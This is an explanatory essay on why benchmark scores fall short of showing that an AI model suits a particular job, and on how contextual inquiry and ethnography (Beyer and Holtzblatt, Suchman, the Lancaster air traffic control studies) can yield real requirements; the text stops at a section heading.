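# Contextual inquiry and ethnography as a basis for judging whether an AI model fits its use

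## Why a good test score does not show that a model suits a job

Contextual inquiry and ethnography are fieldwork methods for learning what people need from a tool by watching them work. In a contextual inquiry, a researcher interviews someone at their workplace, asks about the work as they do it, and checks interpretations on the spot. In ethnography, the researcher observes a group's everyday activity over a long period, often takes part in it, and writes a detailed account. These methods are relevant to AI because people usually judge models by their scores on standard tests, which leave out most of what happens where people will use the models.

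The problem is worst for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which their makers offer for many uses without fixing those uses in advance. A provider is an organisation that makes a model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own setting, such as a clinic that drafts letters with it or a council that uses it to answer residents' questions. Each such job in a particular setting is a downstream use.

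The EU's AI Act uses similar terms, defining an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, without mentioning an intended purpose. Together, the definitions suggest that nobody can state such a model's performance, in the Act's sense, until someone has built it into a system with an intended purpose.

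### Better than another model, or good enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so the models can be ranked by score. A deployer usually needs to know whether a model is fit for use in a particular setting, which means it is good enough on every requirement that matters there. A requirement is a statement of what the system must or must not do to serve the people in that setting. The top-ranked model may fail one of these requirements, while a cheaper, lower-ranked model may meet them all.

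Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, use the example of a drinking glass to separate how well a model does on a test from whether it suits a job. Whether a glass is good depends on who will drink from it. A toddler needs one that will not break, while a host who wants to impress the boss needs something else. They also read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, 195 of which evaluated a machine-learning model. In 175 of these, the researchers tested the model on data from the same distribution as its training data. Only 26 papers gave error bars. Such tests are useful for learning how well an algorithm generalises, but they were not meant to predict what will happen in a hospital.

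Anyone who does treat test accuracy as a sign of fitness takes on six assumptions, which Hutchinson and colleagues write as a chain of approximations. At one end is what the deployer wants to understand, namely how the model will behave among the people and systems around it. At the other is the share of test items that the model gets right:

Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ … ≈ P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

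Here ŷ is the model's prediction and y the correct answer, and the primes mark the test data. To get from the left side to the right, one has to assume that only consequences matter, that the setting reduces to inputs and correct answers, and that the input no longer matters once the model has made its prediction. One also has to put all benefits and harms on a single numerical scale, count every error as equally bad, and assume that the test data resemble the data of the job. Because every error counts equally, a vision system that overlooks pedestrians has the same accuracy whether the people it missed were standing on the pavement or crossing the road. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that evaluators may not be able to avoid every one of these assumptions, but ask them to at least write the assumptions down.

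### What high-scoring models did in people's hands

A model can do much better on a test by itself than people do when they use it for the same task. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

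Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular test of medical knowledge, and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. Missing information may explain the gap, since the user's first message left out some of what the model needed in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. A person with a headache does not know which details matter, so part of the model's job is to ask for them, whereas an exam question already includes them. This difference remains with newer models, but all three models in the study are old and newer ones may ask better questions, so these percentages should not be applied to current models.

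In programming, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses an automated grader to check proposed fixes for real issues from open-source software projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the grader, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the reviewers' decisions. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written by the project's standards. The agents, all from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt and could not revise their work after comments, as a human contributor normally could, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. It also does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

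People who build products on language models seem to have reached a similar view by experience. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them. Several consulted public leaderboards to choose a model to start from, but none ran the large benchmark suites to evaluate a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Part of the problem is that a benchmark may not cover what its name suggests. A "poetry" benchmark, for example, may contain no haiku (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026, *BenchBrowser*). However, some of the people interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) found automatic metrics sufficient, especially when they were improving a model in general, without a particular task in mind.

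### The socio-technical gap

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, a position paper they revised in January 2025, use Mark Ackerman's work to explain why a capable model can fall short in this way. Ackerman studied how people work together through computers, and in 2000 he described a gap between what people need in a setting and what a technical system can provide. He thought the gap was inevitable because human activity is flexible, nuanced and changes with context, while a computer program needs formal categories fixed in advance. For example, a shared calendar records a person as busy or free. The people in the office also know who is free for a client but not for a routine meeting, and they adjust without writing a rule.

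Since no design removes the gap, Ackerman wanted researchers to look for "first-order approximations", workable solutions that meet part of the need and come with a statement of what they leave out. Liao and Xiao ask the same of evaluations. They worry about homogenisation, the tendency for a few general-purpose models to power many applications. If a provider has misunderstood what people need, the mistake can appear in all of those applications.

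The paper sets two goals for evaluation research. The first is to study people's needs, values and activities in downstream uses, and to turn the findings into something evaluators can use, such as a catalogue of typical uses and their requirements. The second is to build evaluations that serve as proxies for those requirements and to state how much of a requirement each evaluation covers. The paper doesn't prescribe a method for studying needs, but contextual inquiry and ethnography are obvious candidates because both start with the activity itself.

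### Realism of context and realism of requirements

Liao and Xiao compare evaluations on two scales. Realism of context is how closely the test situation matches the way people will use the model in a particular application. Realism of human requirements is how closely the thing measured matches what those people need from the model. An evaluation can do well on one scale and badly on the other. If office workers use a model in their own inboxes for a month and the researcher asks them only whether its grammar was correct, the context is highly realistic, but good grammar may be one of their least important needs.

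Both scales descend from older thinking in the social sciences about ecological validity, which now means how well the conclusions of a laboratory study apply to the real situation of interest. Liao and Xiao cite a 2001 account by Mark Schmuckler that divides it into the setting of the test, the materials in it and the responses it records. According to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something much narrower, the correlation between a sensory cue and the object in the world it indicates.

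Brunswik's sense fits benchmarks fairly well. A score is a cue, success in the job is what it should indicate, and the strength of the link between them has to be measured. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind for tests of common sense. The researchers correlated models' scores on these tests with their performance on downstream tasks that require understanding what people mean in context, controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. The commonsense scores predicted downstream performance unevenly. The downstream tasks were also tests, so the study did not measure performance in anyone's actual work.

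The idea of grading evaluations by their distance from real use had an earlier form in research on interpretability, the effort to make models understandable to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real people do the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose with it, and the researcher checks whether, for instance, they catch more errors.
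- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay participants might pick the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and predict what the model will output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for ease of understanding, such as how few features the model relies on.

The formal property is easy to measure, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that models with the property are easier to understand. They also insist that the levels of evaluation inform one another. Liao and Xiao noticed that this scheme substitutes an easier task for the real one and a formal measure for people's needs. They track each substitution on its own scale.

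### The example of summarising messages

Liao and Xiao work through one downstream use, in which a model summarises a person's past emails or chats to help them write their next message. They say the summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand, and be useful for writing that message. The table applies their placement of methods to this case.

| Method | What it involves for message summaries | Realism of context | Realism of requirements |
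|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Software compares the output with a reference summary | Low | Low |
| Benchmark tied to a stated scenario | The same, with the kind of text specified and several measures in place of one | Potentially higher | Potentially higher |
| Generic human ratings | Raters score fluency, consistency and coherence | Low | Higher than a benchmark |
| Ratings with a described setting | Raters first read who will use the summary and for what | Higher | Higher |
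| Controlled study | People write replies with the summaries in a session that researchers arrange | High | High |
| Field study | People use the summaries in their own correspondence | Highest | Potentially highest |

In the standard benchmark, the reference summary may be a sentence that a journalist wrote to introduce a news article, or a summary of a dialogue by an annotator who was told to be brief and extract the important information. In both cases, the software gives higher scores to summaries that resemble the reference. Suppose a colleague asks, halfway down a long thread about a budget, whether the reader can move Thursday's meeting. The meeting doesn't affect the annotator, who summarizes the budget discussion and omits the question. A model that does the same scores well, but its user never answers the question because the summary left it out.

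Comparing a summary with the reference therefore measures coverage only in part, because the annotator decided which points were important. It hardly measures ease of understanding, since a clumsy summary can share most of its words with a clear one. It does not measure usefulness for writing the next message at all, because that depends on who is replying, to whom and why. Human raters may not solve this problem. A rater who sees only the thread and the summary can judge fluency, but Liao and Xiao doubt that anyone can measure usefulness for a reply without knowing when and how people will use the summary. They suggest that raters first read a description of the setting.

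They give HELM as an example of a benchmark with a stated scenario. HELM is a collection of tests that labels each one by task, domain and language, and reports several measures besides accuracy. They welcome it, but object that its scenarios come from the tasks that language researchers already study rather than from common uses of the models. They also object that a long list of measures with no order of priority does little to help a practitioner decide.

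### What realism costs

Field studies do best on both scales, but evaluators also use other methods because field studies take more time and money. A field study needs trained researchers, willing participants and weeks or months, while a benchmark runs overnight. Realistic studies can also be harder to control. METR's study used real maintainers as judges, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. An automated grader is far more consistent, but it checks a narrower set of qualities. What researchers learn in one office also may not hold in the next, a point that Liao and Xiao take from the psychologist Joseph McGrath's work on research methods.

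The medical study by Bean and colleagues is an example of a compromise. Members of the public used real models, but they acted out written scenarios and were not ill. This let the researchers know the correct answer in every case and compare groups, which would have been very hard if they had followed people at home.

Liao and Xiao accept evaluations that need few resources early in development, when the aim is to discard weak candidates and find faults, but not as the only evidence from an organisation that is about to make a model widely available. Evaluators should also base the design of these evaluations on more realistic ones and check them against data from real use. Liao and Xiao leave open how much realism a given decision requires.

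The paper proposes a programme but reports no test of it. It does not show that an evaluation higher on the two scales would have led a deployer to choose a better model than a benchmark did, and Liao and Xiao call their placing of methods coarse and selective. The three requirements in the message example, which are coverage, ease of understanding and usefulness for the reply, are also assumptions. Liao and Xiao suppose that someone has studied the users and identified these requirements, but they did not do such a study themselves.

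## How contextual inquiry and ethnography are carried out

A researcher could replace Liao and Xiao's assumed requirements for message summaries with findings by sitting with people while they read and answer their messages. Contextual inquiry takes a few hours with each person, while ethnography can take months. Both methods exist because people tend to describe their work poorly when they are not doing it.

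### Why people describe their work poorly

Much of what people know about their jobs is tacit knowledge, which they use but do not, or cannot, put into words when asked. In *Apprenticing With the Customer*, Beyer and Holtzblatt (1995) describe asking a secretary how she started her day. She answered, "I don't know, I just come in and get started." She had just arrived at the office, so they asked her to carry on as usual, and she talked them through her routine without hesitating. She hung up her coat and started her computer, then corrected herself, because even before that she checks whether her boss has left something on her chair. She checked the answering machine and the fax for anything urgent. Then she made coffee and, because it was the first of the month, read the counters on the copier and the postage meter.

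One woman routinely dealt with urgent messages first and office upkeep second, but she had never noticed this order. Beyer and Holtzblatt think people remember their work while doing it, since each step reminds them of the next. Objects also help them remember. Another woman could not describe how she made her monthly report, but when they asked her to make one, she took out the previous month's report and started filling in the parts.

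People also merge many events into one general statement. A man told the researchers that he never used a manual's index because the answer was "never in the index", but he could not say what he had looked up. When they watched him search, he used terms from his own job, while the index listed parts of the system. Written procedures may be no better. Beyer and Holtzblatt consider a company's policy manual one of the least reliable guides to how it really develops software.

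These cases come from consultants whose firm coached design teams. They had been taking such teams to customers' workplaces for nine years. The cases show how descriptions go wrong, but not how often people leave out something that matters for a design.

### A session from beginning to end

Beyer and Holtzblatt model the session on the relationship between a master craftsman and an apprentice. The master teaches by doing the work and talking about it rather than by preparing a course, and the apprentice watches and asks questions. The researcher takes the apprentice's role, which most people can imagine without learning a list of interviewing rules. Beyer and Holtzblatt report that engineers, writers and managers could do this after a day of training at most. They add that a specialist in field research would also bring knowledge of work and social structure.

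*Principles of Contextual Inquiry*, a chapter of the 1998 book *Contextual Design*, gives a timetable for a session of two to three hours, though practitioners now often keep it to two. In the first 15 minutes, the researcher explains the project, promises confidentiality, asks permission to record, and gets an overview of the job and the day's tasks. If the worker complains about a tool, the researcher waits to see whether the problem comes up in the work before pursuing it.

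The researcher then takes about 30 seconds to explain the rules. The worker will do her own work while the researcher watches and interrupts, and she can ask the researcher to wait if it's a bad time. Without this explanation, the whole session may be an ordinary interview.

The worker spends most of the remaining time doing her job, while the researcher takes notes by hand, follows her to the filing cabinet and asks what a phone call was about. When something looks odd or seems to follow a pattern, the researcher interrupts. In one session, a man laying out a page on a computer drew a box around a line of text, used it to position the next line, and then deleted the box. The interviewer asked to see that again, and the man replied that the box didn't matter. He explained its purpose only when the interviewer asked why he used one. He wanted the white space to be exactly as high as a line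 of text, and the box gave him that height. Since he thought the box was unimportant, he probably would not have mentioned it in a meeting about what the software should do.

The interviewer then offered the interpretation that everything on the page determines where the other things can go. The man agreed and added that he could not move one thing by itself. Sometimes the worker corrects the interpretation instead. The researchers told the secretary that she seemed to check for urgent messages first, whatever form they came in. She replied that things from her boss mattered most because they were for her to do, whereas a fax or a recorded message might be for anyone. Software that put all her messages in one queue would have lost that distinction.

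In the last 15 minutes of the interview, the researcher reviews the notes and summarizes what seems important about the work. This gives the worker a last chance to correct the summary. In the 2016 edition of *Contextual Design*, Holtzblatt and Beyer say that the basic principles of the interview have not changed in 20 years, although they now also ask about people's wider lives and motives.

### The four principles

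The chapter names four principles behind the session: context, partnership, interpretation and focus.

Context means going where the work happens and focusing on real instances of it. A worker who leans back, looks at the ceiling and says "we usually" has begun to generalise. If she says reports usually come by email, the researcher asks to see one. When the event being studied has already happened, the researcher and the worker go through the most recent case step by step, and the researcher listens for steps the worker has skipped.

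Partnership means that neither person controls the conversation. The worker knows the work, and the researcher has practice in seeing patterns in how people organise it. The researcher may propose a design idea on the spot. If the worker explains why it would fail, the researcher learns something about the job.

Interpretation means working out with the worker what an observation means. A user of an accounting program kept a sheet of account names and numbers beside her monitor, and Beyer and Holtzblatt give three possible readings of it:

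- She needs the numbers but finds them hard to remember. The designers could put the list on the screen.
- The numbers are left over from paper accounting, and she needs only some way to identify each account. The designers could drop the numbers and use names.
- The numbers have to stay for compatibility with paper records, but names are more convenient. The designers could keep the numbers and accept names wherever the program asks for one.

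All three fit what the researcher saw, so someone has to ask the person who works at the desk before deciding which program to build. Likewise, if a worker asks for a particular feature, the researcher reasons backwards to the problem that led to the request, which may have a simpler solution.

A researcher who tells people what their behaviour means could lead them to agree with a wrong interpretation. Beyer and Holtzblatt reply that a person in the middle of a task finds it hard to accept a description that does not fit. When an interviewer called a salesman's car a travelling office, the salesman changed it to a travelling desk. Beyer and Holtzblatt also warn that polite people seldom say "no" outright. A long pause followed by "maybe", or a "yes, but" that introduces a new idea, usually means that the interpretation is wrong. Their argument is plausible for small matters of fact, but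 it rests on their own experience. A clerk who suspects that the researcher reports to her manager has a reason to agree that she follows the official procedure, even if she does not.

Focus means deciding in advance which part of the work the project is about. Three people who watch the same scientist might each notice something different, such as her paperwork, her instruments or her walks around the laboratory, depending on their own backgrounds. A focus helps the researcher see more detail in one area but makes it easier to overlook others. The chapter therefore advises researchers to be suspicious when an action seems pointless or peculiar to one person, and when they find themselves nodding in agreement, because in both cases they may be relying on what they already believed.

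### How a session goes wrong

The most common risk is that the session turns into a questionnaire. The worker stops working, answers a question and waits in silence for the next one, and a nervous researcher asks it. The researcher can fix this by steering the session back to the work.

Other familiar roles cause trouble. If the researcher helped build the software, the worker may start asking for help with it, and the researcher ends up teaching instead of watching. Beyer and Holtzblatt suggest promising to answer questions at the end, unless the worker is too stuck to continue. A researcher who behaves like a polite guest will not ask to see what is in the drawer, and one who becomes a friend may spend the time talking about things unrelated to the project. Asking what will happen next is also a mistake, because the worker can only guess, so a completed past case is a better source.

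If the focus is too narrow, Beyer and Holtzblatt write, the result is "a well-designed system that does the wrong thing".

### Pooling the notes from several sessions

Each session covers one person, and the account of it depends on what one researcher tends to notice. Within about two days, the researcher therefore recounts the session to a small group of colleagues from different professions. They ask about details the researcher may have passed over, and one of them types short notes on a screen everyone can see. Others may draw the sequence of steps in a task. A session typically produces 50 to 100 notes.

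After 15 to 20 sessions at four to six workplaces, the team may have about 1,500 notes. It prints each on a slip of paper and arranges the slips on a wall in an affinity diagram. Someone puts up one note, and the others look for notes that express the same problem or intention. They do not begin with categories, because sorting notes into familiar ones would teach them little. For the same reason, one team that made software for managing versions of files had to avoid the word "version".

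In a project on how people search for things, the team grouped a note from a law office with one from a grocery shop because in both places people looked for the most recent thing first. Grouping two notes about legal cases would only have told the team that lawyers look for cases. The team labelled the group "Recent stuff is best", in the words a worker might use. Teams then combine groups into larger ones until the notes on the wall form an account of the work. Each label stays attached to its notes, so anyone who doubts it can check what a researcher saw and ask the person who was there.

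### What an ethnographer does

An ethnographer usually starts with less of a plan. There is no fixed list of questions, and the fieldworker may need weeks to learn what is worth asking. The work typically begins with negotiating access and getting to know the people and their vocabulary. The fieldworker then spends ordinary working days with them, sits in on meetings, takes notes, and may help with small tasks. Later visits follow up puzzles from earlier ones. *Presenting ethnography in the requirements process* (Hughes, O'Brien and colleagues, 1994) describes the aim as understanding a setting as it naturally occurs, from the point of view of the people in it.

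This length of stay lets a fieldworker see how people divide the work, which may differ from the division in the manual. In one aircraft electronics project, about a hundred engineers worked under a strict written process with tight budgets. *The Uses of Ethnography* (2008), which describes work by the same research group, reports that the plan was so constraining that the engineers often resorted to unofficial fixes to get the work done. Someone who learned the job from the written process would not have known about these fixes and might have specified a tool that prevented them.

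The group was also reacting to task analysis, which breaks a job into smaller and smaller steps. Analysts can describe each step accurately and still miss how one person keeps track of what another is doing, as happened in earlier studies of air traffic control. A single contextual inquiry session can miss this too, because the researcher mostly follows one person.

To get this wider view, ethnographers depend more on other people's goodwill. The fieldworker is a guest in a workplace where the new technology may be meant to replace some of the staff. Managers who arrange the visit may have their own aims, and the people observed may be hard to anonymize in the results.

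### Suchman's photocopier

In the best-known study of this kind in computing, Lucy Suchman studied a large, complicated Xerox photocopier with a computer-based help system meant to teach people to use it. According to *Plans and Situated Actions*, she worked from videotapes of first-time users. The system's designers had assumed that knowing a user's purpose would be enough to make sense of the user's actions. The system inferred the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then treated whatever the user did next as part of that plan.

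If someone misunderstood an instruction but pressed a button that happened to fit the plan the machine assumed, the machine would continue as if they had understood. A human helper might notice the person hesitate or hear them ask a colleague what the instruction meant. In later comments quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman explained that the system had so little access to what people were doing that it could not follow them by assuming a plan. She said that people do make plans but have to adapt them to circumstances as they go.

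Her original 1985 report, *Plans and Situated Actions*, also draws on research into how people repair misunderstandings in conversation. In one example, a speaker counting aloud goes from six to eleven. The listener repeats "Eleven?", and the speaker immediately knows where the mistake is. People constantly rely on such corrections and do not need to predict every misunderstanding.

Anderson thinks this study did more than any other to show what fieldwork could offer designers, because it examined an actual interface whose makers had expected it to avoid the usual problems of comprehension. The recordings were of first encounters, and they show how misunderstandings arose between people and the machine but not how often this happened in offices. The study also relied more on close analysis of short episodes than on months on site, so a researcher can sometimes learn a great deal from a few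 hours of video.

### Shorter forms of ethnography

Few software projects can wait a year for a fieldworker's report. Hughes, King and colleagues (1994) reflected on how they had used ethnography in several projects, and *The Uses of Ethnography* lists four forms, which researchers can combine:

- In concurrent ethnography, fieldwork goes on alongside development. The fieldworker reports to the designers, who build a prototype and send the fieldworker back with new questions.
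- In quick and dirty ethnography, the fieldworker makes brief studies of a large setting to give designers a general sense of it, and accepts from the start that the picture will be incomplete.
- In evaluative ethnography, the fieldworker checks a design or specification that already exists.
- In a re-examination of previous studies, the team reads earlier fieldwork for ideas before it starts designing.

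The quick and dirty form was partly a way to make sense of a project that had gone badly. The group wanted to study software engineers in order to design a tool that would record the reasons for their decisions. The company cancelled the first project they observed, and a manager was reluctant to let a fieldworker watch another team that was under pressure. The group still learned that the tool was a poor idea, because it would work only if everyone on a team used it consistently, and the engineers already disliked the tools they had. Turning the findings into specific design decisions was harder. In a smaller study of an office that was considering more computers, Rouncefield (1994) examined what difficulties the move from paper would cause the staff, but did not propose a design.

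Hughes and colleagues used the evaluative form to study a building society, a British institution that takes savings and lends for homes. A computer company was thinking of buying a model of such a business, meaning a description of its tasks and information flows, as a basis for new software. It asked the researchers to check the model against real work, and they spent about three weeks in two branches. They found that cashiers processed large amounts of paper while customers kept interrupting them, and that nobody could tell in advance whether the next customer would want something simple or complicated. The model left out almost all of this. The company, which already had doubts, withdrew from the negotiations.

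This is close to the position of a deployer deciding whether to buy an AI product, and it suggests that a few weeks can be enough to find a serious mismatch. Showing that a product is suitable would take more fieldwork, because three weeks in two branches may miss problems that occur only at the end of the tax year or in a busier town.

Anthropologists have objected to calling such short studies fieldwork. Sharrock and Hughes (2023) concede that visits of a few days or weeks hardly deserve the name next to the long residence expected in anthropology, but they keep it because the fieldworker still takes a first-hand look. *Rapid ethnographies in the NHS* (2022) reports a more practical criticism, that early rapid methods in health research relied too heavily on structured field guides. Fieldworkers who follow a guide closely are less likely to come across something it doesn't cover. But the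 benefit of additional fieldwork diminishes with time. In their air traffic control project, Hughes and colleagues found that most of the benefit to the design came early.

### Fieldwork compared with interviews, surveys and workshops

Organisations have many other ways to ask people what they need. *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development* (1995) mentions facilitated teams, focus groups, user groups and trade shows, among others. The table roughly compares the main options.

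| Method | Time | Skill | Access | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual inquiry | Two to three hours per person, plus group work on the notes | About a day of training to begin | A place beside someone who is working | How a person does a task and why |
| Ethnography | Weeks to years | Experience in observation and analysis | Lasting acceptance by a group | How people coordinate, and where practice departs from procedure |
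| Interview | Often about an hour per person | Asking clear questions that do not lead | A conversation, anywhere | Opinions, history and reasons that people can put into words |
| Survey | Minutes per respondent, plus preparation | Writing questions and analysing the answers | A way to reach many people | How common a known need or problem is |
| Workshop | Hours or days with a group | Chairing a discussion | Several people free at once | Where departments disagree and what they would accept |

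The methods suit different purposes. A survey is a good way to find out how many page designers use a temporary box for spacing, but researchers have to know about the practice before they can ask about it. A workshop can let the people who write a report and those who read it settle a disagreement, which a fieldworker has no authority to do. Interviews are useful for rare events, since an observer could wait months without seeing one.

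Access is often the hardest part of fieldwork. Vougioukalou, Boaz and colleagues note that researchers in hospitals need formal permissions tied to a detailed protocol, and that each member of staff, patient or relative has to consent individually to observation. Permission to record or copy documents may require further negotiation. Unlike tests of a finished product, fieldwork can begin before anyone has made a design or prototype (*Usability in Practice*, 2002), so a deployer can study the work before choosing a model.

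### What to look for when the planned tool is a language model

*Principles of Contextual Inquiry* describes a case that predates language models but shows what such a study might involve. A worker said that when she received a problem report, she gave it to the word-processing department to enter into the computer. The interviewer asked whether she passed it on automatically. In fact, she had read this one first and sent a copy to the claims department, because she knew it was high priority from a green sticker put on it by the agency that wrote it. After another question, she added that she always phoned the claims department when she sent one of these reports.

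Suppose her employer now wants a language model to read the reports, summarise them and send them to the right department. A fieldworker would first look at the inputs, meaning everything the worker uses to decide. The sticker is not part of the report's text, so a model given only the text would lack the sign of urgency she relies on. Other inputs may come from a phone call, a previous file or her memory of a particular agency. The fieldworker would ask for copies of recent reports, including handwritten and incomplete ones, because the model will have to handle those too.

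The fieldworker would then follow the output to its readers. The typists need a complete text to enter, while the claims department needs to know why it has received a copy. It probably learns this now from the phone call, so a fluent summary that omitted the reason would leave its staff worse off. Sitting in the claims department would show which part of a report they read first and what they do next.

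Existing checks deserve the same attention. The worker reads urgent reports before she sends them, and the call lets the claims staff question her decision. Both checks may be missing from the written procedures, and the employer could remove them by accident if the model sent reports directly. If the plan relies on someone to review the model's summaries, the fieldworker would check whether that person has the source at hand and enough time to read it. A cashier with a queue of customers, as in the building society, would have little chance to compare a draft with the original.

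Finally, the fieldworker would find out the consequences of each kind of error. An urgent report sent as routine may delay a claim for days, while a routine report sent as urgent takes up a few minutes of someone's time in the claims department, though staff may stop paying attention if it happens often. The best evidence is what happened the last time each mistake occurred, including who noticed it and how long it took to fix. Some errors won't have happened before. For example, a language model might invent a policy number in a summary, which a clerk who forwards reports is unlikely to do, so workers could only guess at the consequences. The fieldworker could give them a few summaries of recent reports, one with a wrong policy number, and watch whether they notice it during their usual work. The fieldworker should tell workers beforehand that the test may include errors, and keep the summaries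 out of live cases.

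## Turning observations into written requirements

A fieldworker who had sat beside the woman with the green-stickered report would come back with notes, copies of old reports and a sense of what mattered in her job. Someone would then have to write down what a language model must do, or must not do, to be useful to her, which software developers call requirements engineering. In the early 1990s, sociologists and software engineers at Lancaster University attempted this for air traffic controllers in London, and the engineers published their doubts along with their results.

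### The flight strips

A controller guides aircraft through a block of airspace called a sector. Radar shows where the aircraft are but not where they will be in a few minutes, so the London controllers also used flight strips, paper slips that each described one flight. A strip gave the flight number, the origin and destination, the height, and the time at which the aircraft was due to pass over a radio beacon. It was printed about 40 minutes before the aircraft entered the sector. An assistant fitted it into a holder whose colour showed the direction of flight and handed it to the controller. The controller put it in a rack with the others, usually in order of arrival time, and then wrote every instruction to the pilot on it.

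The airspace was crowded, and a computerised system might have let the same staff handle more flights, but controllers had not liked earlier experimental systems. In *Integrating ethnography into the requirements engineering process*, Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues blame this on designers who built aids for one person at a screen when a team was sharing the work. The Lancaster group therefore had an ethnographer study the controllers while the engineers built a prototype that displayed the strips electronically.

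The ethnographer found that putting a strip in the rack by hand was part of how controllers kept aircraft apart. Suppose a strip arrives for an aircraft due over a beacon at 10:42. To find its place, the controller has to look at the strips for the aircraft due just before and just after it. If one of those aircraft will be at the same height, or if the new aircraft is faster than the one ahead, the controller can notice this well before either aircraft is in danger. A computer that put the strip in the right place would save a few seconds, but the controller would no longer have that reason to look at the neighbouring strips.

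The coloured holders had a similar effect. Assistants had to read the strip to choose a holder, and in doing so they noticed familiar flight numbers with the wrong destination, or arrival times that were impossible for the type of aircraft. They corrected these errors or pointed them out to the controller.

From these observations, Sommerville and colleagues derived three requirements:

- The system should not put a new strip in a default position.
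- The system should not assign strips to coloured holders, because doing this by hand makes someone check the information.
- The system should not reorder the board when a controller adds, removes or edits a strip, and it should support many different orders.

### Requirements about what a system must not do

These are negative requirements, each ruling out something the system could easily do because it would disrupt a practice that matters. An engineer who had not seen the fieldwork would probably have specified the opposite. In *Cooperative Systems Design*, Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues cite the common guideline that computers should take over repetitive tasks, such as comparing and sorting records. Sorting strips by time is easy to program, and official procedure already called for that order.

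Interviews might not have prevented the mistake. Some controllers told the researchers that "working the strips" was the essence of the job, but a rule against automatic sorting is hard to derive from that remark. People who are asked what a computer should do are also more likely to name a new function than to ask that one be left out.

The fieldwork contradicted a second guideline, that people should be able to adjust a program's display to suit themselves. Although controllers had individual habits and so seemed good candidates for this, a chief controller would walk around the room, glance at the racks and help a junior colleague who was heading for trouble. Even slight differences in how the strips looked would have slowed this down. Sommerville and colleagues therefore decided the system must not allow any adjustment that would stop others from understanding the display at once.

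Sommerville and colleagues write that the ethnography produced "pointers to appropriate design decisions" rather than specific, detailed requirements. The three requirements above do not specify how large a strip should be on the screen or how a controller should move it. They describe most of what they learned as constraints on the design. They recommend more conventional analysis afterwards to fill in the details, because an ethnographer can show that an action is important but usually cannot say how a computer should support it.

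The prototype did not follow all three requirements exactly. Controllers had to place strips themselves, but the computer gave each strip a coloured border according to its heading, which was equivalent to choosing the holder. The developers added automatic checks on the flight information but kept the handover from assistant to controller manual, so that a person could still notice errors. They could relax the requirement because they knew the reason for it. Someone who had only the written requirement would have had to obey it or ignore it. The change may still have let some errors through, since automatic checks find only the kinds of error a programmer anticipated.

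Controllers who tried the prototype reacted positively, but the developers had not connected it to a radar simulator or compared it with a version that sorted the strips automatically. The study gives good reason to believe that placing strips by hand helped controllers see conflicts, but it does not show how many they would otherwise have missed. The ethnographer stood in for a controller in early tests and found only fairly minor faults, while real controllers later found major ones. Sommerville and colleagues think an observer cannot learn some technical aspects of the job just by watching. They call their conclusions from this single experiment tentative.

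Negative requirements are likely to matter for language models too, because models often take over reading and writing that seem routine. A clerk who summarises an insurance claim has to read it, and may notice that the date of the accident is later than the date of the claim. If a model writes the summary, the clerk has less reason to read the claim. A fieldworker who had seen clerks catch such errors might write that the model must not show its summary until the clerk has entered the main dates. The model's score on a summarising benchmark would not show the need for this requirement.

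### Keeping requirements connected to the notes

The Lancaster engineers also had to turn a diary of events into something a programmer could use. They experimented with a program called the Designer's Notepad, which could keep a requirement linked to the observation behind it. Their record of how a flight strip is prepared went through three stages. It began as free text about an assistant who tears a strip off the printer, checks it, corrects any errors and fits it into a holder. The engineers then filled in a form with the inputs, outputs and steps of the process. Finally, they drew a diagram of how information moved from one step to the next.

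Each stage was easier to program from than the one before, but each left something out. A diagram can show that an assistant checks the strip, but not that the assistant checks it only because they need to choose a colour. Sommerville and colleagues warn that structured methods of analysis discard an immense amount of useful information in this way, so they kept the free text beside the diagram.

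The engineers and sociologists also disagreed about whether to divide the work into separate requirements. When the engineers asked which requirements were critical, the sociologists found the question very hard because they saw the control room as a whole whose activities made sense only together. The engineers accepted this but pointed out that nobody can build a system without deciding what to support and what to leave out, and the sociologists eventually agreed to make such judgements. An evaluator judging whether a model fits its use faces the same difficulty, because a test also has to look at one thing at a time.

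### Coherence, a method for engineers without an ethnographer

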